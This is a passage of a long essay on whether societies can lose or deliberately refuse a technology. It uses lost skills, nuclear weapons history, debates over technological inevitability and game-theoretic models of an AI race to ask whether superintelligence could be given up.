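Suppose a/b is 9 for a barbed fishing spear, a made-up value because nobody has measured it. The population needed to maintain the skill, N*, is then exp(8.42), or about 4,550 people. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 Tasmanians in the eighteenth century. With N = 4,000, average skill at making the spear falls by 0.13b per generation, or by b in about eight generations. An easier tool with a/b = 7 needs only about 620 people, so skill at making it would rise by 1.87b per generation on the same island. The islanders could therefore get better at making some tools while forgetting how to make others.

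*Model 9*, an online tutorial on Henrich's work, illustrates the idea with fishhooks, which are hard to make. If a large population has many good hook-makers, it doesn't matter much when a few of them fail to pass on the skill, but a population with only a handful can lose the ability to make fishhooks. Henrich (2006), defending the paper, explained that by "skill" he had meant knowledge as well as manual dexterity.

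The model faces serious objections. Its threshold is extremely sensitive to a/b, which no one can observe. Raising a/b from 9 to 10 moves the threshold from 4,550 people to about 12,400, so the model could be made to fit almost any history. It also assumes that everybody can find and copy the best practitioner. If children learn only from their own parents, the b ln N term drops out and population size has no effect. The archaeological evidence is also sparse, since wood, hide and string rarely last thousands of years in the ground. And people may stop making a tool because they no longer need it.

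*The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) rejects population size as a general explanation for changes in hunter-gatherer technology. Its objections concern the evidence and don't affect the algebra in Henrich's model. The model therefore still shows that a society can lose a useful skill without a catastrophe or anyone deciding to give it up, but it doesn't establish that this happened in Tasmania.

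### Recipes, makers and demand

Better-documented losses have had different causes. The Byzantines attacked ships with Greek fire, a liquid that burned on water. They kept its composition secret among a few people to protect it from enemies, but this also meant that the knowledge could be lost if those few died or were disgraced, and eventually nobody knew the recipe. According to The Technium, the current consensus is that Greek fire was crude oil shot through a bronze pump.

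The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek bronze calculator from around 100 BC, used fine gears to predict eclipses. Divers found its remains in a shipwreck. In this case, the people who knew how to build the device disappeared. No manual survives, and historians know of no gearing as intricate from the next thousand years.

A technique can fall out of use for lack of demand even when its instructions survive, as happened with Roman concrete. The architect Vitruvius described the mixture of lime and volcanic ash in the first century BC, and scribes went on copying his book. But after the western empire fell, hardly anyone in Europe was paying for harbours and vast domes, so there was little work for builders who knew how to use concrete.

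### Could anyone uninvent the bomb?

Nuclear weapons seem the hardest technology to lose, since so much about them is in print. But the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that people could uninvent them, in a study reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Their argument depends on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge, in their definition as quoted by Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy without meeting. Tacit knowledge is what they haven't written down and perhaps can't. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote the same year, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions.

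Textbooks of nuclear physics will last, barring a social catastrophe. But the founders of the Los Alamos laboratory, where the first nuclear bombs were designed, badly underestimated how much they would need besides the physics. A plan from the autumn of 1942 provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems, such as casting explosives evenly, that the physicists had expected to be simple.

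The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that computer programs, some a million lines long, didn't remove the need for judgement, which people acquired by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing how tests turned out. Some of this testimony came from people with an interest in opposing a test ban. But supporters of a ban at the laboratories didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who had the most reason to.

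The history of other countries' bombs gives some idea of how long re-creation takes. MacKenzie supplies these dates:

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Help with the design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's diagram and detailed description of the American bomb |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
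| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Shredded but legible Soviet data on implosion |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | About 10 | Not reliably known |

The Soviet and British teams set out to copy the American bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. When the Soviet project's leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still took several years to master the implosion system.

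These dates don't isolate the time needed to learn bomb design, because every country on the list also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. America's second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, is a better test because it opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents and the national stock of bomb material. Its first two bombs fizzled, one so badly that its tower was left standing, and it had no success until March 1955, partly because it chose to try new designs. The national programmes were more cautious, and documents plus a few years of hard practice were enough for their first tests, all of which seem to have worked.

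MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that anyone starting again would know a bomb can be built, that related industries such as nuclear power preserve some of the skills, and that there may be an easier route to a crude bomb than any government has taken. They still expect that after a gap of perhaps two generations, rebuilding an arsenal would take enough effort that inspectors and intelligence agencies would have a chance of noticing.

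The United States has since lost a piece of its own nuclear technology by accident. Its W76 warhead contains a material code-named Fogbank, which government plants made in the 1980s. By 2000, when the warheads were due for refurbishment, officials had few records of the process, nearly everyone who understood it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reported in 2009 that the government had spent $69 million on the resulting production problems and that the first refurbished warhead came a year late. The auditors blamed much of the delay on bad management, including a failure to use the pilot plant as planned. The loss was temporary, since a rich government badly wanted the material back and managed to make it again.

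### What would remain of AI

If governments stopped all work on more capable AI for forty years, the published methods would survive. Thousands of people and libraries hold copies of the papers that explain how to train large language models, and no agreement could recover every copy. The same is true of publicly released model weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what a model can do. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a drive the size of a paperback. A society could choose not to use these methods and weights, but it couldn't eliminate them. A company could still delete weights it had never released, and they would be lost if nobody had stolen a copy.

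A model's weights contain abilities that nobody has put into words, as with tacit knowledge, yet anyone with the file can copy them exactly, as with explicit knowledge. Bomb designers take their judgement with them when they retire, but if a model can do part of an AI engineer's job, that part of the engineer's skill remains available as long as the file survives and there is a machine to run it. This makes AI harder to uninvent than the bomb, and increasingly so as models do more of the work of building their successors.

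The machines would be easier to lose. Processors wear out, and replacing the best of them requires some of the most demanding factories ever built, with lithography equipment that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to make. If those factories closed for a generation, their written procedures would probably help about as little as the Fogbank records did. But Kelly's point about needs applies here too. Phones, cars and hospitals also depend on advanced chips, so a society is unlikely to let chip-making die out just to get rid of AI. It could more easily stop making the specialised processors that AI developers use, or limit how many of them anyone may assemble in one place. The ability would then be unused rather than lost, because the factories could switch back.

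Large training runs and the teams that manage them are the parts of AI development a society could most plausibly lose. A frontier run uses many thousands of processors together for weeks or months. Some of the know-how is in code and internal documents, but engineers also need experience to judge which faults matter and whether a strange result will go away on its own. Few people have that experience, which comes only from doing such runs. In Henrich's terms, this is a hard skill in a small population. If the teams broke up and nobody trained replacements, the skill would fade, though the nuclear record suggests that a determined state could recover it in years rather than generations. Smaller training runs, which universities and hobbyists can manage, would preserve some of it.

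Giving up a technology permanently would therefore take more than waiting for people to forget it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and meanings, and argues that lasting disarmament requires dismantling all of them. For AI, that network would include the companies whose business is building larger models and the prestige of working for them.

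MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that knowing a weapon is possible encourages others to build it. Before Hiroshima the Soviet Union had only a modest bomb project, and afterwards Stalin gave it top priority, partly because everyone could now see that an atomic bomb was possible. Britain's test in 1952 likewise helped persuade the French that they could build one. The concession doesn't yet apply to superintelligence, because nobody has shown that it can be built. If a society built a superintelligence and later dismantled it, others would still know it was possible, whereas stopping now would leave them without that proof.

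## Whether inventions arrive in a fixed order

On one view, inventions become possible in a fixed order, and people make each one soon afterward. Players of the strategy game Civilization know the network of dependencies between inventions as a tech tree. Superintelligence might be the next invention in this order, although nobody has shown that it can be built.

The boldest recent case for a fixed order comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that the tech tree is "discovered, not forged". They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches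 the valley floor. So a person can only hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. (The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.)

### Prerequisites and dates

Some inventions require earlier ones. Nobody could have built a telescope before someone learned to grind lenses. An article in Asterisk, by the maker of an online chart of the history of technology, describes more than 1,550 technologies and over 1,700 links from earlier inventions to later ones. The links show what inspired inventions as well as what they required. The Colt revolver inspired an astronomer's rapid-fire camera of 1874, which inspired a French physiologist's "photographic gun", which probably inspired Thomas Edison's film camera, but film cameras don't require revolvers.

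Even a true prerequisite sets only the earliest date at which an invention could appear. Hourglasses need blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago. Water clocks, which work on a similar principle, are much older. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans began building mechanical clocks. So people apparently made no hourglasses for some 1,300 years after they had what they needed to make them.

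Barnett and colleagues say that invention usually follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. They estimate from the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022, a gap of about two years, compared with thirteen centuries for the hourglass. The obvious difference is that OpenAI was well funded and trying to build the most capable model it could, while there seems to have been little urgency to invent the hourglass.

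### Two inventors at once

The main evidence for quick invention is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom the Mechanize founders quote, thought that scientific discoveries were normally made by several people independently, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

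Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, tried to measure how often more than one person pursues the same invention. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, he took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and searched for rival efforts. For 105 of them, he found that someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt at one. For 72, or 38 per cent, more than one inventor succeeded or came close.

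Rates of independent discovery are far lower in ordinary research. The economist Clancy puts the rate for scientific papers at about 2 to 3 per cent in *How common is independent discovery?* Some of the best data come from structural biology, where teams deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database before publishing. More than one team worked on about 2.9 per cent of the proteins. For American patents the rate is nearer 0.02 per cent. If an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that somebody else will publish it, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰).

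These findings are compatible if researchers concentrate on problems they already know are important. Superintelligence is such a problem, so Potter's figures are the better guide to it, and they support Mechanize's position. But his list contains only inventions that somebody made, so it can't show how many equally feasible inventions were never made.

A rough estimate is possible. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, a chapter of his book What Technology Wants, describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,546 cases of invention and counted how many had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare chance events. Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are interchangeable and inventions inevitable. Yet a Poisson distribution also predicts how many possible inventions have no inventor at all. If each has λ successful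 inventors on average, the share that nobody makes is e^(−λ). Among those that somebody does make, the share with two or more inventors is

1 − λ / (e^λ − 1)

Setting this equal to Potter's 38 per cent gives a λ of about 0.89, and e^(−0.89) is 0.41. On these assumptions, about four in ten comparable inventions would have gone unmade over the period in which a rival could have made them. The true share may well be smaller, because inventors often give up when they hear that someone has beaten them, which hides duplicates. If all 105 of Potter's cases count as duplicates, the share falls to about a quarter, so simultaneous invention can be common even when many possible inventions are missed.

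Simultaneous invention shows that an invention seldom depends on one person. If ten teams each have an independent 30 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that they all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, and if one team drops out it rises only to 4 per cent. But the chances are no longer independent if the teams agree to stop, and if all ten keep the agreement, they all fail. Having many teams makes such an agreement harder to reach and to police, but it doesn't make the invention certain if the agreement holds.

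Hall and Héroult both wanted cheap aluminium and worked in economies that would pay for it. Potter's own explanation for multiple invention is that important problems attract many people, who use the same tools and materials and so reach similar solutions. If people had stopped wanting cheap aluminium, or stopped paying for the search for a way to make it, they would have removed the common cause of both inventions.

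Kelly cites the physicist Spencer Weart, who found that six teams separated by enmity or secrecy during the Second World War each derived the four-factor formula. Engineers use this formula to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Three of the teams were American, and the others were French, German and Soviet. Since all six were trying to harness nuclear energy, somebody was almost bound to find the formula. But four teams treated it as mere theory. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those later made a bomb.

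### Societies that never met

Isolated societies make a better test, because they have no common funders and can't copy each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its peoples had been developing separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spaniards both had irrigated and terraced fields, street grids, the concept of zero, dyed cotton, money, stone monuments and tax officials. Spain hadn't invented most of these itself (zero came from India by way of the Arabs), so the comparison is between two hemispheres. It still supports the idea that farming societies with similar needs find similar solutions.

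Kelly tried to measure how similar the order of inventions was across regions. The archaeologist John Troeng had listed 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. People in the Americas also came up with 22 of them. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the sequences and found a correlation of 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of the similarity arises because some inventions require others, as weaving cloth requires thread. Other regularities have no obvious cause, such as rock art always coming before sewing and pottery before metalwork.

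However, Troeng's list leaves out anything that only one or two regions invented, so it can't show how much the regions differed. This kind of correlation also doesn't measure delay. If one region had made every invention exactly 5,000 years after another, the coefficient would still be 1. For people who fear superintelligence, a delay that long would be about as good as a permanent refusal.

Over shorter periods, separation leads researchers in different directions. The First World War largely cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and its allies, and a study Clancy describes found that the titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. The work of American and Soviet mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been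 unable to solve for twenty years, and learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on similar problems.

### The completion conjecture

Long before Mechanize, Nick Bostrom made a more careful claim, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease. The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as flight, and not particular machines. It sets no date, and it allows for people obtaining a capability and never using it.

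Bostrom accepts that funding can bring some capabilities forward and leave others until later. He thinks the neglected ones would arrive anyway, because general progress in instruments and understanding would eventually make them achievable with a tiny effort.

Suppose a machine would cost $100 billion to build today, and progress in other fields halves the cost every five years. It would cost about $100 million in fifty years and about $100,000 in a hundred. A ban that at first had to restrain only a few giant companies would eventually have to restrain anyone who could afford an expensive car. But if work in those other fields stopped too, the cost would stay at $100 billion and the original ban would still be enough. The conjecture therefore depends heavily on whether development continues, and how widely.

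Governments could halt work on AI training methods and advanced chips while research into medicine, farming and transport continued. Development as a whole would not have ceased, so the conjecture would still predict superintelligence, provided it is possible. But Bostrom says the conjecture would be false if people could develop some important capability but never did, even though research continued. A lasting refusal to build superintelligence would be such a case. The conjecture therefore cannot prove that a refusal must fail, because anyone who thinks a refusal could last already thinks the conjecture may be false.

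If a society refused to build superintelligence but left the rest of science alone, some of that science would keep making superintelligence cheaper to build. The society would have to tighten its restrictions over time or extend them to that research.

### Wheels on toys

The Aztecs are also evidence against a fixed order. The Mechanize founders listed the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations arrived at independently. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, notes that the Aztecs and other peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. Some historians explain the missing carts by the lack of animals to pull them. Drago is not convinced, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows. The Incas had llamas and still loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The Maya had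 roads, including a limestone causeway that ran almost straight for more than sixty miles.

The Mesoamericans understood the principle of the wheel, had goods to move, and in places had good roads, but they didn't develop carts. This seriously weakens the claim that societies develop roughly the same technologies in the same order. It does less to weaken a similar claim about capabilities, since they could already move goods with porters.

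Drago concedes that Mexico City is full of wheels today, and a determinist could say that carts were merely late. Drago replies that this makes the determinist's thesis unfalsifiable, because any missing invention can count as one that hasn't arrived yet. He adds that wheels reaching Mexico from Spain would show only that technologies spread, not that every society invents them.

The charge is fair against the image of the stream and the valley, which gives no date by which a technology should appear. It is less fair against a narrower claim later in the Mechanize essay, that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if the technology offers "quick, overwhelming" economic or military advantages. A critic could test this claim by agreeing in advance which technologies qualify and when they should exist by, much as Borretti proposes for inevitability claims in general. Barnett and colleagues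 partly do this when they exclude human cloning because, they say, any competitive benefit would take decades or more. Drago suspects them of judging a technology's usefulness by whether people went on to develop it. That would make the argument circular, and the only way to rule this out is to judge usefulness beforehand.

Drago also argues that societies at a given level of technology can choose what to develop first. Nothing requires tools for cyberattack to come before tools for defence. Subsidies supported renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels, and the American government paid for a Moon landing long before any market would have. He thinks AI arrived early because of choices that weren't the most profitable at the time. Google published the design behind today's language models, and donors who expected no return funded OpenAI. If he is right that such choices brought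 AI forward by decades, other choices could presumably have delayed it. This is a good argument that the date of AI's arrival wasn't fixed, but it doesn't show that anyone could have put AI off for ever.

Another objection is that single events can redirect history. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and may have prevented a nuclear war. If history has many such moments, the argument goes, small differences should add up and technological histories should diverge.

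This is weaker evidence against the thesis than Drago's wheels are. A nuclear war might have ended technological development, but Bostrom's conjecture already makes an exception for that. If development had resumed, the survivors would have been working with the same chemistry. Trends can also be predictable when details are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A small event can upset a fixed order only if it makes a lasting change to which technology people adopt.

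### How an early lead becomes permanent

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Brian Arthur, the economist behind the logic-circuit simulation, worked out one way this can happen. In his model, two technologies, A and B, do the same job and improve as more people use them. Half the buyers, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each buys and keeps whichever technology is better for them at that moment.

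Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, an article in an online encyclopedia of economic history, supplies some numbers. At the start an R buyer gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and an S buyer gets the reverse. Every ten earlier buyers of a technology add 1 to its payoff, which works out at 0.1 per buyer. The market might then develop like this:

| Buyers of A so far | Buyers of B so far | A's lead | Payoff of A to the next S buyer | Payoff of B to the next S buyer | An S buyer chooses |
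|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | B |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 11.0 | 12.0 | B |
| 55 | 40 | 15 | 13.5 | 14.0 | B |
| 61 | 40 | 21 | 14.1 | 14.0 | A |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 18.0 | 14.0 | A |

Between the third and fourth rows, six consecutive buyers happen to be type R, which has a 1 in 64 chance of happening at any given point. S buyers now choose A as well, so nobody buys B again and A's lead grows with every sale. If those six buyers had all been type S, A's lead would have shrunk to 9 and either technology could still have won.

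S buyers switch to A when 8 + 0.1a is greater than 10 + 0.1b, where a and b are the numbers who have already bought each technology. This means S buyers switch when A's lead passes 20, and R buyers switch to B when B's lead passes 20. Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with each buyer, as if decided by a coin toss. On average, it takes 21², or 441, buyers for either technology to reach a lead of 21. Someone who knew every buyer's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. When popularity makes a technology more expensive instead of better, early accidents average out and the two share the market.

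In the model, early intervention is also cheaper than late intervention. If a government bought the first ten units of A, A's chance of winning would rise from 50 per cent to 74 per cent (31/42). Once A was 200 buyers ahead, persuading the next S buyer to choose B would take a subsidy of more than 18, nearly twice what B was worth to that buyer at the start.

The winning technology needn't be the better one. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to every buyer at first and gains 1 for every ten buyers, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3. Each buyer chooses A because it is worth more at the time. But if they had all chosen B, it would have matched A after 30 buyers, and after 90 it would have been worth 31 compared with A's 19. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that a company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and make its profit later. Puffert replies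 that this requires someone to know in advance that B will turn out better, and with new technologies people often don't.

Railway gauge is a real example. The engineer George Stephenson had worked on a mining tramway near Newcastle whose rails were 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he kept that width for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Later lines copied it so that their trains could run on connecting track. More than half the world's railway routes now use it, although many engineers would choose a broader gauge if they could start again. Arthur suggests that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars in a similar way, through a temporary advantage in the late 1890s.

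This is strong evidence against the claim that humanity would develop the same technologies "in roughly the same way", but it has little bearing on whether people would have had railways or cars at all. Arthur's model excludes refusal because he assumes that each buyer must replace a machine that is wearing out, so everyone has to take A or B. The model can show how a society ends up with one kind of AI instead of another, and why changing course gets harder as chips, software and skills accumulate around the leader, but not whether a society could do without both.

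### Where the tree can be cut

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy argues that policy can probably have a large effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but he suspects that the major ones tend to turn up eventually. The evidence fits this view well. Policy could still matter a good deal for superintelligence, because the timing and details could determine whether people know how to control such a system when it arrives.

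The best-supported part of the Mechanize thesis, that inventions depend on prerequisites, can also help people who want to refuse a technology. Whoever controls a prerequisite can hold back every invention that needs it. The largest AI training runs need chips made with ASML's machines, so a government that wanted to prevent superintelligence could start by restricting those machines.

This kind of control would last only until someone found another route, such as a training method that worked well on ordinary processors. Bostrom expects people to find indirect routes like this if research continues. The control would also need the few countries that make the chips and the equipment to cooperate, and we can't predict from the tech tree whether they would. Barnett and colleagues think countries would not hold back for long, because any that chose not to adopt AI would quickly fall far behind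 the rest.

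## How competition takes the choice away

The fear of falling behind could lead every country to help build something that none of them wants. The economist Jakub Growiec thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive this way. He thinks most people would rather nobody built it, but that their preferences won't count because no one decides for humanity as a whole. Some large events do result from one person's decision, such as Vladimir Putin's to invade Ukraine or Sam Altman's to release ChatGPT. But many of what people call humanity's decisions are equilibria, the combined result of countless choices that each make sense given what everyone else is doing.

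Growiec calls this process Moloch, after an ancient Semitic god. It usefully matches supply to demand in markets, but it also makes climate change hard to stop. He thinks the few victories over Moloch, such as taking lead out of petrol and CFCs out of refrigerators, came at a high cost. Inventors like James Watt mattered at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but he argues that impersonal market forces set its course after that.

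### Why technology seems to run itself

Allan Dafoe, who leads work on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he describes the patterns that drew him to the subject. Archaeologists find simpler societies the deeper they dig. The German and Japanese economies returned to their pre-war paths within about a decade of the Second World War. Some long trends also hurt the people living through them. For example, the typical person's health probably got worse after people adopted farming and stayed worse for thousands of years. Such harm would be hard to explain if history were just the sum of what people were trying to achieve.

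Scholars who favour social shaping study particular inventions closely and find only people making decisions. Dafoe thinks they are right about what they can see at that scale, but wrong to dismiss the larger patterns. He compares them to scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make waves. When a colleague discovers that the sea rises and falls with the Moon, they ignore the discovery because the colleague can't explain how the Moon moves the sea.

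Dafoe's own explanation is competition. Critics of determinism used to say that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. He replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Most groups can ignore a new technology when it appears. But if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. War is rarely needed to force the change. Governments imagine defeat and reform to avoid it, much as aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels instead of crashing aeroplanes. A historian who reads the minutes of their meetings may find only talk of national greatness or efficiency, even where competition drove the reforms.

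His main example is Japan, whose rulers had turned away from firearms and most foreign contact for about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon, handed out white flags so that the Japanese could signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return the next year with more ships. Japan had been able to keep to its earlier choice only while stronger countries left it alone. After some fifteen years of upheaval, it set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

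Dafoe admits that few cases are this clear, and that military competition has declined considerably in the modern era, although governments still act out of fear of losing ground to an adversary. Japan also held out for two hundred years, which is a long time. Perry's steamships gave the United States an advantage because they posed little danger to the United States itself. The more likely a technology is to destroy everyone, including whoever builds it, the weaker the pressure to adopt it should be.

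### A game for two powers

Suppose two powers each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or to hold, meaning not to build it. If both hold, each gets 0. If only one builds it and there is no catastrophe, the builder gains 10 and the other loses 8. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, so each gets 1 on average if there is no catastrophe. If either builds it, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both at −90. These numbers are invented so that the reasoning can be followed exactly.

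| The power | Its rival | The power's expected payoff | At p = 0.05 | At p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds | 10 − 100p | 5 | −10 |
| Holds | Races | −8 − 82p | −12.1 | −24.4 |
| Races | Races | 1 − 91p | −3.55 | −17.2 |

At p = 0.05, racing is better whatever the rival does. It gives 5 instead of 0 against a rival that holds, and −3.55 instead of −12.1 against one that races. So both powers race and end up at −3.55, though both would get 0 if both held. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the same structure underlies the familiar argument that "if we don't build it, they will".

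At p = 0.2, racing alone would bring an expected loss of 10, so a power does better to hold if its rival holds. If the rival races, the power still does better to race. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, both powers holding or both racing, and both prefer the first.

The game changes at p = 0.1, where 10 − 100p = 0 and racing alone stops being worthwhile. (Below about p = 0.011, both powers gain on average from a race, so there is no dilemma.) If a safe win is a gain of G and a catastrophe is a loss of C, the threshold is G/(G + C). A government that put the loss at 990 instead of 90 would have a threshold of 1 per cent. Two governments that agree on the odds of catastrophe could therefore still be playing different games, if one thinks a catastrophe would be worse than the other does.

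Several formal studies find a similar switch. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, finds that mutual restraint can become stable once the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), by Root, also for RAND, finds that including existential risk in the game could create conditions for cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, goes further and argues that a superintelligence race is already a trust dilemma, because no state would survive human extinction. But states act on the danger they perceive, so this applies only to governments that accept how dangerous a race would be.

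*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for one power being ahead, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If two powers are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires, the outcome under the paper's formulas depends on the ratio of how bad a catastrophe would be to how good winning would be. Both powers race if that ratio is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. When one power is ahead, the one behind is harder to restrain. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time on equal terms, it has no reason to race against a rival that pauses, but the rival will pause only if the ratio is at least 3.6.

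However, a pause in these equations isn't a refusal to build superintelligence. When both powers pause, one of them still wins, and its superintelligence is perfectly safe. The result is an argument for waiting until the technology is safe, and it doesn't show that a state would want to give the technology up. (Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a prohibition.)

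The two-power game leaves out a lot. It happens once, whereas real powers watch each other for years and can change course. It has no option to build slowly and carefully. It assigns a value of 0 to both powers holding back, which ignores any cures or wealth that a safe superintelligence might have brought, and it gives the loser no share of them. It also assumes that the race itself does no harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, which would be a harm even if nobody finished building superintelligence.

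### Once the rival is racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race has begun, the size of the possible catastrophe no longer deters anyone. In the two-power game, the advantage of racing over holding against a rival that races is (1 − 91p) − (−8 − 82p), or 9(1 − p). The loss of 90 from a catastrophe cancels out because a power suffers it whoever causes it. A power that held back would give up its chance of winning without becoming any safer.

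Tan models a race over time and assumes that the rival accelerates. Under some conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", rational players deploy AI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. The region gets larger as the catastrophe gets worse. Smaller disasters along the way wouldn't stop the race either, since the winner would still take nearly everything. This seems to contradict the RAND report, but Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins. In the two-power game, their case corresponds to facing a rival that holds, and Tan's to facing one that races.

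One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If the winner in the two-power game had to give the loser 5 of its 10, the threshold would fall from 10 per cent to 5/95, or about 5 per cent, and racing against a rival that also raced would be worth less than half as much as before. But the winner would have to keep this promise after becoming powerful enough to break it.

The risk of catastrophe cancels out in the two-power game only because a second racer doesn't add to it. Suppose a lone builder has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but haste raises the chance to 30 per cent when two powers race. Joining the race then gives a payoff of 1 − 27.3, or −26.3, which is worse than the −24.4 from holding. Holding becomes the better choice once the chance with two racers exceeds about 28 per cent. Tan's conclusion therefore depends a good deal on how much carelessness a race produces.

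### What rivalry does to caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; republished in a journal in 2016) models how much care developers take when n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

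If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, every team has the same 1/n chance of winning. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se. The cost is extra risk in the cases where the team wins anyway, or ε/n. The two balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

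| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

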